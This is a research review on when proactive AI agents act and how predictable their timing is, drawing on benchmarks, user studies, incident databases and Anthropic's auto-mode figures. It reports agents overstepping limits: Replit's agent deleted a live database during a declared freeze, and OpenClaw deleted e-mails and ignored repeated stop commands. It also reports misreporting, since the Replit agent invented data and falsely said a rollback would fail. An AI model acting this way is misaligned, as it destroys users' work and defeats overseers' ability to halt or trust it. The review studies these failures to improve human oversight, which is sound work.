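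Participants agreed much more on windows. A typical window was six or seven turns wide, and 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone accepted. The next table shows how often a choice suited another member of the group. For this table, the researchers scored models and participants the same way, leaving out each participant's own vote.

| Who chose the turn | Matches a member's ideal turn | Falls in a member's window |
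|---|---|---|
| Participants, before seeing others' choices | 31.3% | 67.7% |
| Participants, after seeing them | 40.6% | 76.1% |
| Models, whole conversation | 37.1% | 76.8% |
| Models, live | 11.8% | 34.5% |

Most of the participants would fail a test that accepted only one exact turn. By this measure, models that can see the whole conversation choose about as well as the people who were in it, which isn't obvious from the 57.8% figure. Windows are therefore a fairer standard, though "someone's window" is lenient. A model that posts the museum message at turn 14 passes because Chloe accepts that turn, even though Ana and Ben don't.

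Participants tended to agree when something in the conversation clearly called for the message, such as a question about the bus fare. A rule that the agent answers factual questions when asked might therefore make its timing both appropriate and predictable. But under that rule, the agent would not send the museum message unless someone asked about opening hours.

### ProActor and the reward for acting early

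*ProActor*, the method for training agents to schedule tasks, treats early action very differently from PITCH. Its agent follows a conversation between a client and a professional, such as a loan officer. At each turn, the agent lists software actions that might help, fills in the details it knows, and marks each action as pending or ready.

The researchers tested it on 692 customer-support dialogues and 97 mortgage consultations. A language model that could read each whole dialogue, including later turns, had marked the turns at which each action was ready. The support dialogues also record the actions that human assistants took, and the model had marked 87% of these as ready by the turn when the assistants took them. The researchers then discarded the dialogues in which the labels fitted the record poorly.

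*Action consistency* measures whether the agent chose the reference action and filled in the right details. Three other metrics measure timing. *Proactive timing* is the share of predicted actions that come no later than the end of the reference window. The *fault trigger rate* is the share of actions marked ready that don't belong in the dialogue at all. The *ready action rate* measures how readily the agent marks actions as ready.

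None of the three penalises an action for coming too soon. Suppose the reference window for opening a customer's account runs from turn 10 to turn 14. An agent that marks the action as ready at turn 2 gets full credit for proactive timing, while one that waits until turn 15 gets none. PITCH would count acting at turn 2 as a mistake.

The difference partly reflects the tasks. Getting a customer's record ready early has no downside for the customer, while a message in a group chat takes everyone's attention. ProActor's agent also proposes actions in these tests without carrying them out. But an agent that sends an application at turn 2 may not have the right details yet, and the timing score wouldn't show this.

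The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, by reinforcement learning. At each turn of a dialogue, the model produced four answers, and another language model compared and scored them. It gave extra credit for marking an action as ready at "the earliest relevant dialogue turn", reduced that credit the longer the delay, and deducted credit for false triggers. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A second version mixed this score with one for matching the reference actions.

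The table compares the two versions with the strongest prompted models on each set of dialogues. The overall score combines the timing and consistency measures.

| Dialogues and model | Proactive timing | Fault trigger rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: Claude Sonnet 4, tracking earlier actions | 0.227 | 0.063 | 0.60 |
| Support: ProActor, timing reward | 0.235 | 0.071 | 0.73 |
| Support: ProActor, mixed reward | 0.252 | 0.109 | 0.68 |
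| Mortgage: Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| Mortgage: Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.076 | 0.0001 | 0.73 |
| Mortgage: ProActor, timing reward | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.56 |
| Mortgage: ProActor, mixed reward | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.62 |

The improvement in timing is small when measured against the best prompted models, although *ProActor* describes it as significant. On the support dialogues, the gains of 0.008 and 0.025 are smaller than the standard deviations of ProActor's scores. ProActor also marked more wrong actions as ready. On the mortgage consultations, prompted models took the first three places overall. The training did achieve a good balance on the support dialogues, with a model that is probably much smaller than its commercial rivals.

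The separate scores are more informative than the overall ranking because an agent can get better at choosing actions while getting worse at timing them, which a single correctness score would hide. Telling GPT-5.1 to reason before answering on the support dialogues raised its action consistency from 0.318 to 0.429 but lowered its proactive timing from 0.202 to 0.164. A version of Qwen that the researchers trained to copy the reference answers had the highest consistency, 0.482, but one of the lowest timing scores, 0.114.

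### Whether anyone had to predict the agent

Both studies score an agent's timing against a preferred or reference moment, so neither measured how predictable that timing was. In PITCH, the original participants marked when they would have wanted a message, and outside people took the agent's role by deciding when to send one, so nobody had to predict when an agent would act. ProActor's tests involved no users. The paper describes how people could mark the earliest suitable turn for an action, but it reports no results from doing so.

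An agent could score perfectly on PITCH and still surprise everyone in the chat. Ana, Ben and Chloe don't know that the agent has looked up the museum's opening hours, so they have no reason to expect a message when they start planning Monday. An agent that posted every message after turn 20 would be easy to predict once people knew the rule, but it would miss many of the participants' windows. Their preferred turns varied widely, with the middle half falling between 27% and 73% of the way through the conversation.

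Ana can scroll past an unexpected message about a museum, but a client would find it harder to ignore a loan application that an agent submitted at an unexpected moment. *ProActor* recommends getting the user's explicit consent before irreversible actions like this. Asking for consent would also warn the client that the agent was about to submit the application, although the client still couldn't predict when the agent would ask.

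## The Proactivity-Gym study of correct work done at the wrong time

An agent can ask for permission before it submits a loan application and still ask at a bad moment. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) scores permission, timing and the quality of the work separately. The September study consists of a simulation called Proactivity-Gym, in which agents help made-up users for several days, and a survey of 30 people.

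The researchers divide a user's day into *interaction time*, when the user is active and may need the same computing power as the agent, and *sleep time*, when the agent can work without competing for it. They also distinguish three levels of autonomy, in which the agent prepares material without showing it, suggests something for the user to review, or carries out the task without further confirmation.

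### A week with a simulated user

Proactivity-Gym has 10 scenarios from areas such as travel, shopping and research. Each covers 7 to 10 simulated days and contains 10 to 19 tasks. A simulated clock sets off events at planned times, and what the agent does on one day affects the next. For example, an order may lead to a delivery problem. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules decide whether the user approves a request. While the user is asleep, the agent can't deliver messages or get approval.

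In the shopping scenario, a user called Jordan asks on Monday evening whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should notice that Jordan also needs a £10 cable, and return on Tuesday morning to check the stock. On Tuesday Jordan has only 20 minutes free, which isn't enough for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. The agent should therefore deal with the purchase on Tuesday and put off the warranty until Sunday.

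Each scenario comes with three user profiles. The "Reviewer" wants to approve the purchase plan before the agent saves it and the order before the agent places it. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but not place the order. The "Operator" lets the agent save the plan and place the £160 order.

The researchers tested nine models with three harnesses (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), in 23 of the 27 possible combinations. They ran each combination three times on every scenario with each profile, for 90 runs per combination. All the models ran without extended reasoning. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, which now have successors.

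### What each score counts

*Task capability* is a score from 0 to 100 that combines checks of whether the agent looked up the right information, produced what the task required and got the content right. Language models judge quality without regard to timing or permission.

*Temporal allocation* depends on one decision per scenario, like Jordan's on Tuesday. The agent passes only if it takes up the urgent task and explicitly puts off the other. It fails if it reviews the purchase but never mentions the warranty.

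The study measures trust with two scores. *Depth agreement* is the share of tasks on which the agent went exactly as far as the user wanted. For *judged trust*, two language models read the log and rate from 1 to 5 how much the user would trust the agent.

The table shows five of the nine models, averaged over the harnesses.

| Model | Task capability | Temporal allocation | Depth agreement | Judged trust |
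|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

Opus 5 is the only model that averages 20% or more on temporal allocation, but the harness makes a large difference. Opus 5 scored 41.1% with Claude Code and 62.2% with OpenClaw, and GPT 5.6 Sol reached 25.6% with OpenClaw.

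Most failures came from not explicitly deferring the less urgent task. Across all combinations, agents took up the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly deferred the other only 11% of the time. Agents therefore often prioritized correctly without telling the user what would happen to the other task. Deferral is the part of the score closest to predictable timing, since a user who reads that the agent will return to the warranty on Sunday knows when to expect it.

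Capability and temporal allocation correlate only weakly across individual runs (r = 0.31), which Oh and colleagues take as a sign that gains in one don't reliably bring gains in the other. But each run either passes or fails on allocation, and only about a tenth pass, which limits how high the correlation can go. When scores are averaged for each of the 23 combinations, the correlation is about 0.76. The more capable models also tended to be better at allocation, though a single run can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

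Judged trust includes a rating for "understandability", which covers whether the user can predict what the agent will do. Opus 5 got 4.72 out of 5, although it went as far as the user wanted on only about half the tasks. Both figures could be right, because an agent that always asks is easy to predict but still annoys an Operator. Agents often held back, making no valid attempt to execute delegated tasks in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%. But a language model gave the understandability rating, and nobody tested it by having users predict the agent's actions.

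### Help now or help overnight

The 30 people in the survey were students and professionals familiar with language models, and 26 had used agents. They read 14 scenarios, three of which were about when the agent should work.

In one case, the user is finishing a job application due that evening, and the agent offers to write up their work history for the next application. Doing it now would use 6 of the 10 points left in the user's AI allowance, leaving too few for the current application, which needs 8. The agent could instead work from 23:30 to 00:30 on the renewed allowance, and the user would find the result at 07:00.

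Participants accepted correct help that competed with current work in 26.7% of 90 responses. They accepted overnight help in 97.8%, even though it needed revision the next morning, and were willing to spend about 20 minutes on average correcting it.

The two percentages come from slightly different questions. For the flawed overnight work, participants said whether they would use it rather than produce the material themselves. In a closer comparison, participants refused the immediate help but accepted overnight help in 63 of the 90 responses.

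The study also deliberately made the immediate help unattractive by having it delay the user's current task or use up something the task needed. When the researchers removed that conflict and the immediate option required only ten minutes of review, 64.4% still preferred overnight help. One participant who preferred the agent to work during the day said of overnight work, "I cannot correct it midway".

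In the job-application scenario, participants knew when the agent would work under either option. Their answers are therefore good evidence that people care about appropriate timing, but they can't show whether people value being able to predict when an agent will act.

### The agent that stopped asking

In another part of the survey, participants read logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rated their trust in it at days 2, 4 and 7. The agent always did the work correctly, but it didn't always ask first or go ahead when the user wanted it to.

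In one log, the user is taking a language class, and the agent can book 15-minute review sessions and set reminders. On day 1 the user tells it, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2 the class app posts a unit on ordering in a café. The agent proposes a session for 20:00 the next day and adds it once the user agrees.

The user repeats the instruction on day 3. On day 4 the app posts a unit on asking for directions, and the agent adds a session for 19:30 the next day without asking, then tells the user. The slot is free, and the user can delete the session at any time.

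When an agent went from following the user's wishes to ignoring them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on the five-point scale. It rose by 1.27 after the opposite change. In logs where the agent followed the user's wishes, ignored them and then followed them again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Yet participants rated the final action's appropriateness at 4.71.

That last figure can't come from all 30 people, because no average of 30 whole-number ratings rounds to 4.71. All three averages could come from seven people, or a multiple of seven. The agent had only one chance to win back trust, so we can't tell from the log how long a full recovery would take. An explanation might speed recovery. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust in a robot that had let people down returned to 7.89, close to its earlier level, if the robot explained itself, but only to 6.21 if it didn't.

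### Broken instructions and surprise

On day 4 the agent acted without warning and also did something the user had twice told it not to do, and either could have lowered trust.

The agent's timing wasn't especially hard to foresee, because on both days it responded to a new unit in the app. After day 2, the user could expect the agent to deal with the next unit soon after that unit appeared. But the user couldn't foresee that the agent would skip the question, which is closer to mode confusion than to a surprise about timing.

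Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, had 20 annotators label timing and overreach separately in 8,000 responses from 10 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 3,575 responses the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. Most of the 8,000 responses were only reminders, so this doesn't contradict the models' reluctance to execute tasks in Proactivity-Gym. Of the 312 rejected actions that had real effects and came at a good time, 238 went beyond what the situation or the user's permission supported. The day-4 session would probably be among those 238.

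Breaking an instruction can lower trust even when the agent takes no unannounced action. In some logs, the user had told the agent to go ahead by itself, and trust fell when it kept asking needless questions, even though they gave the user more notice.

Acting without approval still seems to be the worse fault. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent with complete work that ignored the user's wishes and one with incomplete work that respected them. Participants chose the respectful agent in 68.3% of comparisons when the user had required approval, but in only 15.0% when the user had delegated the task. Surprise could explain part of the gap. So could the loss of a decision, because a user can still decide after a needless question but not after the agent has acted.

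People can also object when no instruction has been broken. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use a real agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. In one, it wrote an e-mail to a professor and sent it without a preview. All 20 students named the missing check as the riskiest part, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the e-mail. Their wish for an approval step averaged 4.65 out of 5 for this task, compared with 2.85 or less for the others. But their ratings of how well they had understood beforehand what the agent would do didn't differ significantly between tasks, so they probably wanted a chance to decide more than a forecast.

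The driving-simulator study by Du and colleagues suggests the opposite. Explanations given before the car acted raised trust in it without offering participants a veto, and participants rated their trust lower when the car also asked for permission (p = 0.04).

The survey's trust ratings can't isolate the effect of predictability, because participants were told to consider it together with accuracy, consistency and liking. Participants also judged written records, as in PITCH, rather than finding an unexpected session in their own calendars. Someone using the agent might mind such a session more, or might hardly notice it.

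### An experiment to separate the two causes

A better experiment would vary permission and foresight independently. Suppose 200 people let a real agent book review sessions in their own calendars for four weeks, one session each weekday. For the first two weeks, the agent asks before adding anything. Then the researchers have a randomly chosen half switch it to "go ahead without asking", while the rest leave it on "ask first". For the last two weeks, the agent adds every session without asking in both groups, though only half the participants have allowed this.

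Every evening during the final two weeks, all participants get a message saying that the agent will deal with a session the next day. Half the people in each group are also told the exact time, such as 15:40. The agent acts at the same varied times whether or not people know the time, so the timing should be equally convenient for both halves. Nobody can cancel an action in advance, because people who knew the time could then block the action as well as predict it.

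The average trust ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Knows the time | Doesn't know the time |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the agent to go ahead | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Told the agent to ask first | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Here, breaking the instruction lowers trust by 1.5 points, and not knowing the time lowers it by 0.4. The people who allowed the agent to go ahead but didn't know when it would act matter most for judging predictable timing. The agent does correct work for them, with permission and at moments no worse than anyone else's, so if they trust it less than people who knew the time, not knowing must be the reason. If the 0.4 drop appeared only in the bottom row, unforeseen timing would matter only when the action was also unauthorised.

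If ratings typically differ between people by about one point, detecting a gap of 0.4 points with 80% probability takes roughly 200 participants. The agent would deliberately break the rule for half of them, so the sessions should be easy to delete.

Other researchers have already used parts of this design. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) kept an assistant's 18 actions the same and varied only whether each one needed permission, ran automatically or was blocked. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), professional developers worked with a proactive assistant for five days.

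Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, varied agents' predictability while keeping their performance about equal. Thirty people played a missile-defence game with agents that helped them aim. Some agents always missed in the same direction, and others missed in random directions. Among the accurate agents, people trusted the predictable one more (7.82 compared with 6.28 on an 11-point scale). Among the inaccurate ones, predictability made no difference (2.16 and 2.17). The study varied where agents aimed, not when they acted, but its results suggest testing timing with an agent that already books sessions well, since poor work could hide any effect.

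## Coding agents that start without notice or stop to ask

Accidents usually combine poor work with unexpected timing, because nobody designs them to isolate one from the other. Two of the best-known accidents with AI agents happened while the user believed the agent would wait.

### A deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. According to TechTarget, Lemkin complained on 17 July, the eighth day of the experiment, that the agent was inventing data and reports. Soon afterwards the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

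Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the chat. SaaStr writes that enforcing a real one was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". The app also kept its test and live data in a single database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised.

The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model composes such explanations afterwards and the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

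Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a planning-only mode, which Replit had introduced by October 2025. It lets developers discuss the work without the agent changing any code or data (Sawers (2025)). SaaStr doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze.

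Lemkin would never have wanted this deletion, so a requirement for correctness is enough to rule it out. But the freeze also gave him reason to expect that the agent would not act yet, and that expectation was wrong. One of Replit's remedies, separate databases, limits the damage without making the agent easier to predict. The other is a planning mode. If it works, users can rely on nothing changing until they leave it, though it doesn't improve what the agent does afterwards.

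### Four messages to stop

Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, the agent that Pochampally and colleagues had students try, to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The same arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter summary. Yue reported that the instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting.

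Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, so she ran to the computer it was working on and stopped it there. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 e-mails. A speaker at a technology conference that March said the agent had deleted the entire inbox.

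Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). But she had watched the agent wait before and expected it to wait again, which is how most people learn to predict a tool. Her prediction failed because it depended on the length of the conversation, which she hadn't tested. Nothing in her account suggests the agent told her its instructions had changed.

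Yue might have agreed to delete some of the e-mails that the agent deleted. For those, the agent's only fault was acting before she had decided. The accounts don't include the number of such e-mails, so we can't tell from this case how much harm the timing alone caused.

### Plans that turned into edits

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In Plan mode the agent works out a plan with the user, in Agent mode it edits files, and in Ask mode it can only search and answer. Several users have reported on Cursor's forum that the agent switched from planning to editing by itself. Cursor's staff acknowledged the problem, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked what happened in each case.

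The most serious report, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, concerns a November 2025 version of Cursor. The user came back to the desk to find almost 50 new files, and others changed or deleted. The conversation contained an instruction to implement the plan, which the user denies having typed. Cursor's agent wrote most of the report's analysis, so the explanation of the cause is only a guess. A staff member replied that the team knew about execution without confirmation and was working on it.

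In *Plan mode*, a user reports that a January 2026 version of Cursor switched from planning to editing "without warning" while the user was still asking questions and refining a plan. Staff called this a known issue and explained that Plan mode had every tool enabled, so whether the agent planned or edited depended on how the model interpreted the user's messages. No setting at the time strictly blocked the switch, so staff suggested asking questions in Ask mode.

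The third report, Baumgarten's *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* (2026), describes a version from March. The agent had suggested a heading for the plan, and the user replied "let's use it", meaning the heading, but the agent carried out the whole plan. A staff member asked about a setting named "Auto-Approved Mode Transitions" and said Cursor shouldn't move to Agent mode automatically unless the setting included that change. The user posted the setting and later reported that the switch had happened again. Staff couldn't reproduce the problem but later wrote that an update had addressed it.

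The misread heading comes closest of these cases to a pure failure of timing, because the user presumably meant to carry out the plan later. But the plan was unfinished, so some of the edits may have been wrong as well as early.

Cursor's switches resemble the uncommanded mode transitions of airliners in that users learned of them from the results. A pilot who knows the speed limit that triggers a transition can watch the airspeed approach it, but Cursor users could not anticipate a switch this way because no published rule determines whether "let's use it" counts as permission. Cursor staff advised users to pick a specific model while planning, since letting Cursor choose one made its behaviour more variable.

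The aircraft's transition is also intended, whereas Cursor's staff treated the one in their product as a fault. A programmer who has saved a copy of the project can usually undo the edits, but a pilot can't undo a descent.

The Replit and OpenClaw cases are less like the airliner cases because the agents had no mode to switch out of. Both users treated instructions in a conversation, "freeze" and "don't action", as settings. This is a kind of mode confusion in which the user believes in a mode that doesn't exist.

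### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues include both cases in a study of how interactions between people and agents fail. They searched 3,754 entries in two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or a failure that didn't arise between an agent and the people around it.

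That left 695 incidents, which the researchers sorted into 12 types of failure that can overlap. They also graded each incident by autonomy. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. It was high in the other 242, meaning the agent worked by itself between points of human involvement. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well.

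Four of the types concern whether people could see the agent's actions coming or stop them.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
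| Limited visibility: users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |

The Replit deletion illustrates insufficient control, and the OpenClaw case illustrates a failed intervention. Wang and colleagues illustrate the lack of timely intervention with another accident, in which a Cursor agent deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. Someone watching the screen could hardly have understood the problem and reacted in that time. They would have needed a pause or a warning before the deletion to have a chance of stopping it.

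A lack of timely intervention appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This difference would be expected if agents do more between human decisions. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each failure is, because the databases contain only reported incidents. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the two groups involve different generations of technology.

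The search also missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 entries they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new type of failure, so the list of types is probably more reliable than the counts.

None of the 12 types records whether the user could have foreseen when the agent would act. The closest type, limited visibility, covers both what the agent will do next and what it has already done. The databases also don't record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether there was a point at which it should have asked. So the study shows that people often lacked a chance to step in, but not how many were surprised by the timing.

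### Consent and veto

A designer can give people that chance in two ways. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At the fifth level, the computer carries out an action only if the person approves. At the sixth, it tells the person beforehand and goes ahead unless the person stops it. Aviation researchers call the fifth level *management by consent* and the sixth *management by exception*.

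The difference between needing consent and allowing a veto matters most when the user doesn't answer. Suppose the calendar agent plans to move an appointment at 18:00 and sends a message at 17:45, while the user is on a flight. If the agent needs consent, the appointment stays where it is until the user lands. If the user has only a veto, the agent moves it at 18:00. A veto therefore protects only users who see the notice in time, while requiring consent can leave work undone for hours.

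The two methods also let users predict different things. After reading the notice, a user knows the action will happen at 18:00. If the agent needs consent instead, the user knows that nothing will happen before they reply, but usually can't tell when the next question will come.

Consent protects people only if they understand what they are approving. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with airline pilots. In simulated descents, the pilots often failed to notice conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially under time pressure, so they could not make an informed decision about consent.

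### What Anthropic reports about approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission to run a single command, but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company published them to justify replacing most of the permission prompts with an automatic check.

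A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. The gap between approval rates for plans and commands may not come from attention either, because someone may reject a sound plan if they prefer another approach.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

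The announcement also says that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 commands that the check allowed. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, adding a human tester's review to the automatic check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943.

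People also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports Anthropic's explanation that approval becomes a habit.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers usually are. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment, and a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. In a separate comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

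Other research also finds that approval prompts are a weak safeguard. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, while another 20 whose prompt explained the combined effect of the agent's steps approved 24%.

### When auto mode goes back to asking

Anthropic calls the new setting *auto mode*. A classifier model checks each action before it runs and either allows or blocks it. If the classifier blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

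This return is itself an uncommanded mode transition. Suppose a programmer leaves the agent working at 22:00, and at 22:40 the classifier blocks three actions in a row. The agent stops to ask, and at 07:00 the programmer finds a question instead of the finished work. The rule is public and simple, but the programmer couldn't have predicted when the agent would stop, because that depended on what the classifier would block. Still, unlike Cursor's switch, which made the agent act when it would otherwise have waited, this transition makes the agent wait, so the likely harm is a lost night of work.

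Auto mode spread quickly. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans a week later, though people who had already set a different default could keep it. On 22 October the company said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Large organisations still had to opt in as of August, and in October Anthropic promised to e-mail their administrators before any change.

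### Foreseeable pauses that protect poorly

An agent that asks before every command is about as predictable as an agent can be, but if Anthropic's testers are typical, its user approves about six in seven dangerous commands. The automatic check is harder to predict, because the user can't see which commands the classifier will block, but it catches far more of the dangerous ones. A critic could reasonably conclude that designers should work on correctness and stop worrying about whether users can predict when an agent will act.

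The critic is right that predictable timing can't replace a check on the action itself. The testers knew when the dangerous command would run, since their own click would start it, but this didn't help them because they had misjudged the command or hadn't read it.

Frequent, foreseeable pauses may make people less careful. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. But Anthropic's data can't separate the effect of the prompts' predictability from that of their frequency, and equally frequent prompts at irregular moments might have made people no more careful.

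But the experiment doesn't show that users of auto mode can do without a forecast. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It would presumably allow a correct, harmless edit to a file that the user was about to change by hand. The user would have the same problem as someone whose calendar agent fills a slot just before they do, and detecting harm more accurately wouldn't prevent that problem.

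Anthropic built auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who know this can predict that the agent won't take these actions on its own, provided the classifier recognises them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### How often an agent should stop

If people stop paying attention to frequent prompts, an agent could ask less often and choose when to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) use a model to calculate when it should. They presented the model at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference.

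The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents on tasks such as booking a trip. Most of the agents ran to the end before anyone checked the result, and seven of the eight disliked this. When the result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained it and waited for the agent to redo everything from there.

The model turns this pattern into a calculation of time. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake spoils all the later steps. Let c be the time the user needs to check a result, d the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, and r the time the agent needs to redo a step. If the user last confirmed step i and the agent next stops at step j, the expected remaining time is

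$$T(i,j) = c + p^{\,j-i}\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\big[(m-i)d + (j-m+1)r + T^*(m-1)\big].$$

Here T\*(k) is the shortest expected remaining time once the user has confirmed step k. The second term covers the case where every step since i was correct. The sum covers each possible position m of the first mistake, including the time to find it, redo the work and continue. The formula leaves out the time to explain the correction, because the user must explain it wherever the agent stops. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the stopping points that give the lowest total.

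A small example shows how much time an extra stop adds and saves. Suppose an agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the user needs 10 seconds to check a result and 2 seconds to inspect a step. The agent makes at most one mistake and gets that step right on the second try.

| First mistake | Check only at the end | Check after step 4 and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170 s | 180 s |
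| Step 2 | 324 s | 254 s |
| Step 7 | 234 s | 236 s |

The extra stop saves 70 seconds if the mistake comes early, because the agent doesn't have to redo steps 5 to 8. It adds a little time if the mistake comes late or the agent makes none.

Zhou and colleagues tested the full model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's stopping points, people took 13.5% less time on average than when they checked only at the end (229 seconds compared with 265). They took about 29% less time when the mistake came early and 2% less when it came in the middle, but 4.5% more when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate stops.

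The time saved in everyday use would probably be smaller. Each person did only one trial without a mistake, so the paired comparison of times couldn't include those trials. At the success rates the researchers assumed, between 87.5% and 93% per step, about a third of tasks would contain no mistake, and in those tasks the extra stops would only add time. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with a simpler one, such as stopping halfway, although the researchers simulated some alternatives.

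A more serious weakness of the model is its assumption that people notice a mistake whenever they check. If the user in the example catches the mistake in step 2 at the halfway stop only 13.6% of the time, the rate for Anthropic's testers, and otherwise finds it at the end, the average saving falls from 70 seconds to about one second. People may be better at reviewing several finished steps than at approving a command, since the tasks are different, but anyone designing a schedule for real use would need to measure this.

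The model also measures only time, so it omits harm that redoing a step can't fix, such as a deleted database or inbox. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents might always stop before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agents are.

The schedule can also surprise people. Participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, but the model scheduled frequent ones because the agents often failed at shopping. If the model updates its accuracy estimates as the agent works, the stops will move, and a user who has learned to expect one after step 4 may wait for a question when none is scheduled. The program calculates the stops before the task begins, so an agent could show them to the user at the start and announce any change.

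## How to write a timing requirement and check a design against it

An agent can show its planned stops before it starts, but users can rely on them only if the agent is required to keep to them. The requirement has to be written precisely enough for a program to check it against a log of what the agent did.

### The parts of a timing requirement

The table lists seven things a timing requirement should specify. It combines points from the earlier cases and is not an established standard. The times are only examples.

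| Part | Example for the calendar agent | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A guest declines, or two entries clash | Most simulator pilots didn't know the height at which the go-around mode became available |
| Earliest and latest moment | Between 2 and 5 minutes after the trigger | A car may have to start a lane change within a set number of seconds |
| Notice period | 2 to 10 minutes | A factory worker expected a beep before the rollers moved |
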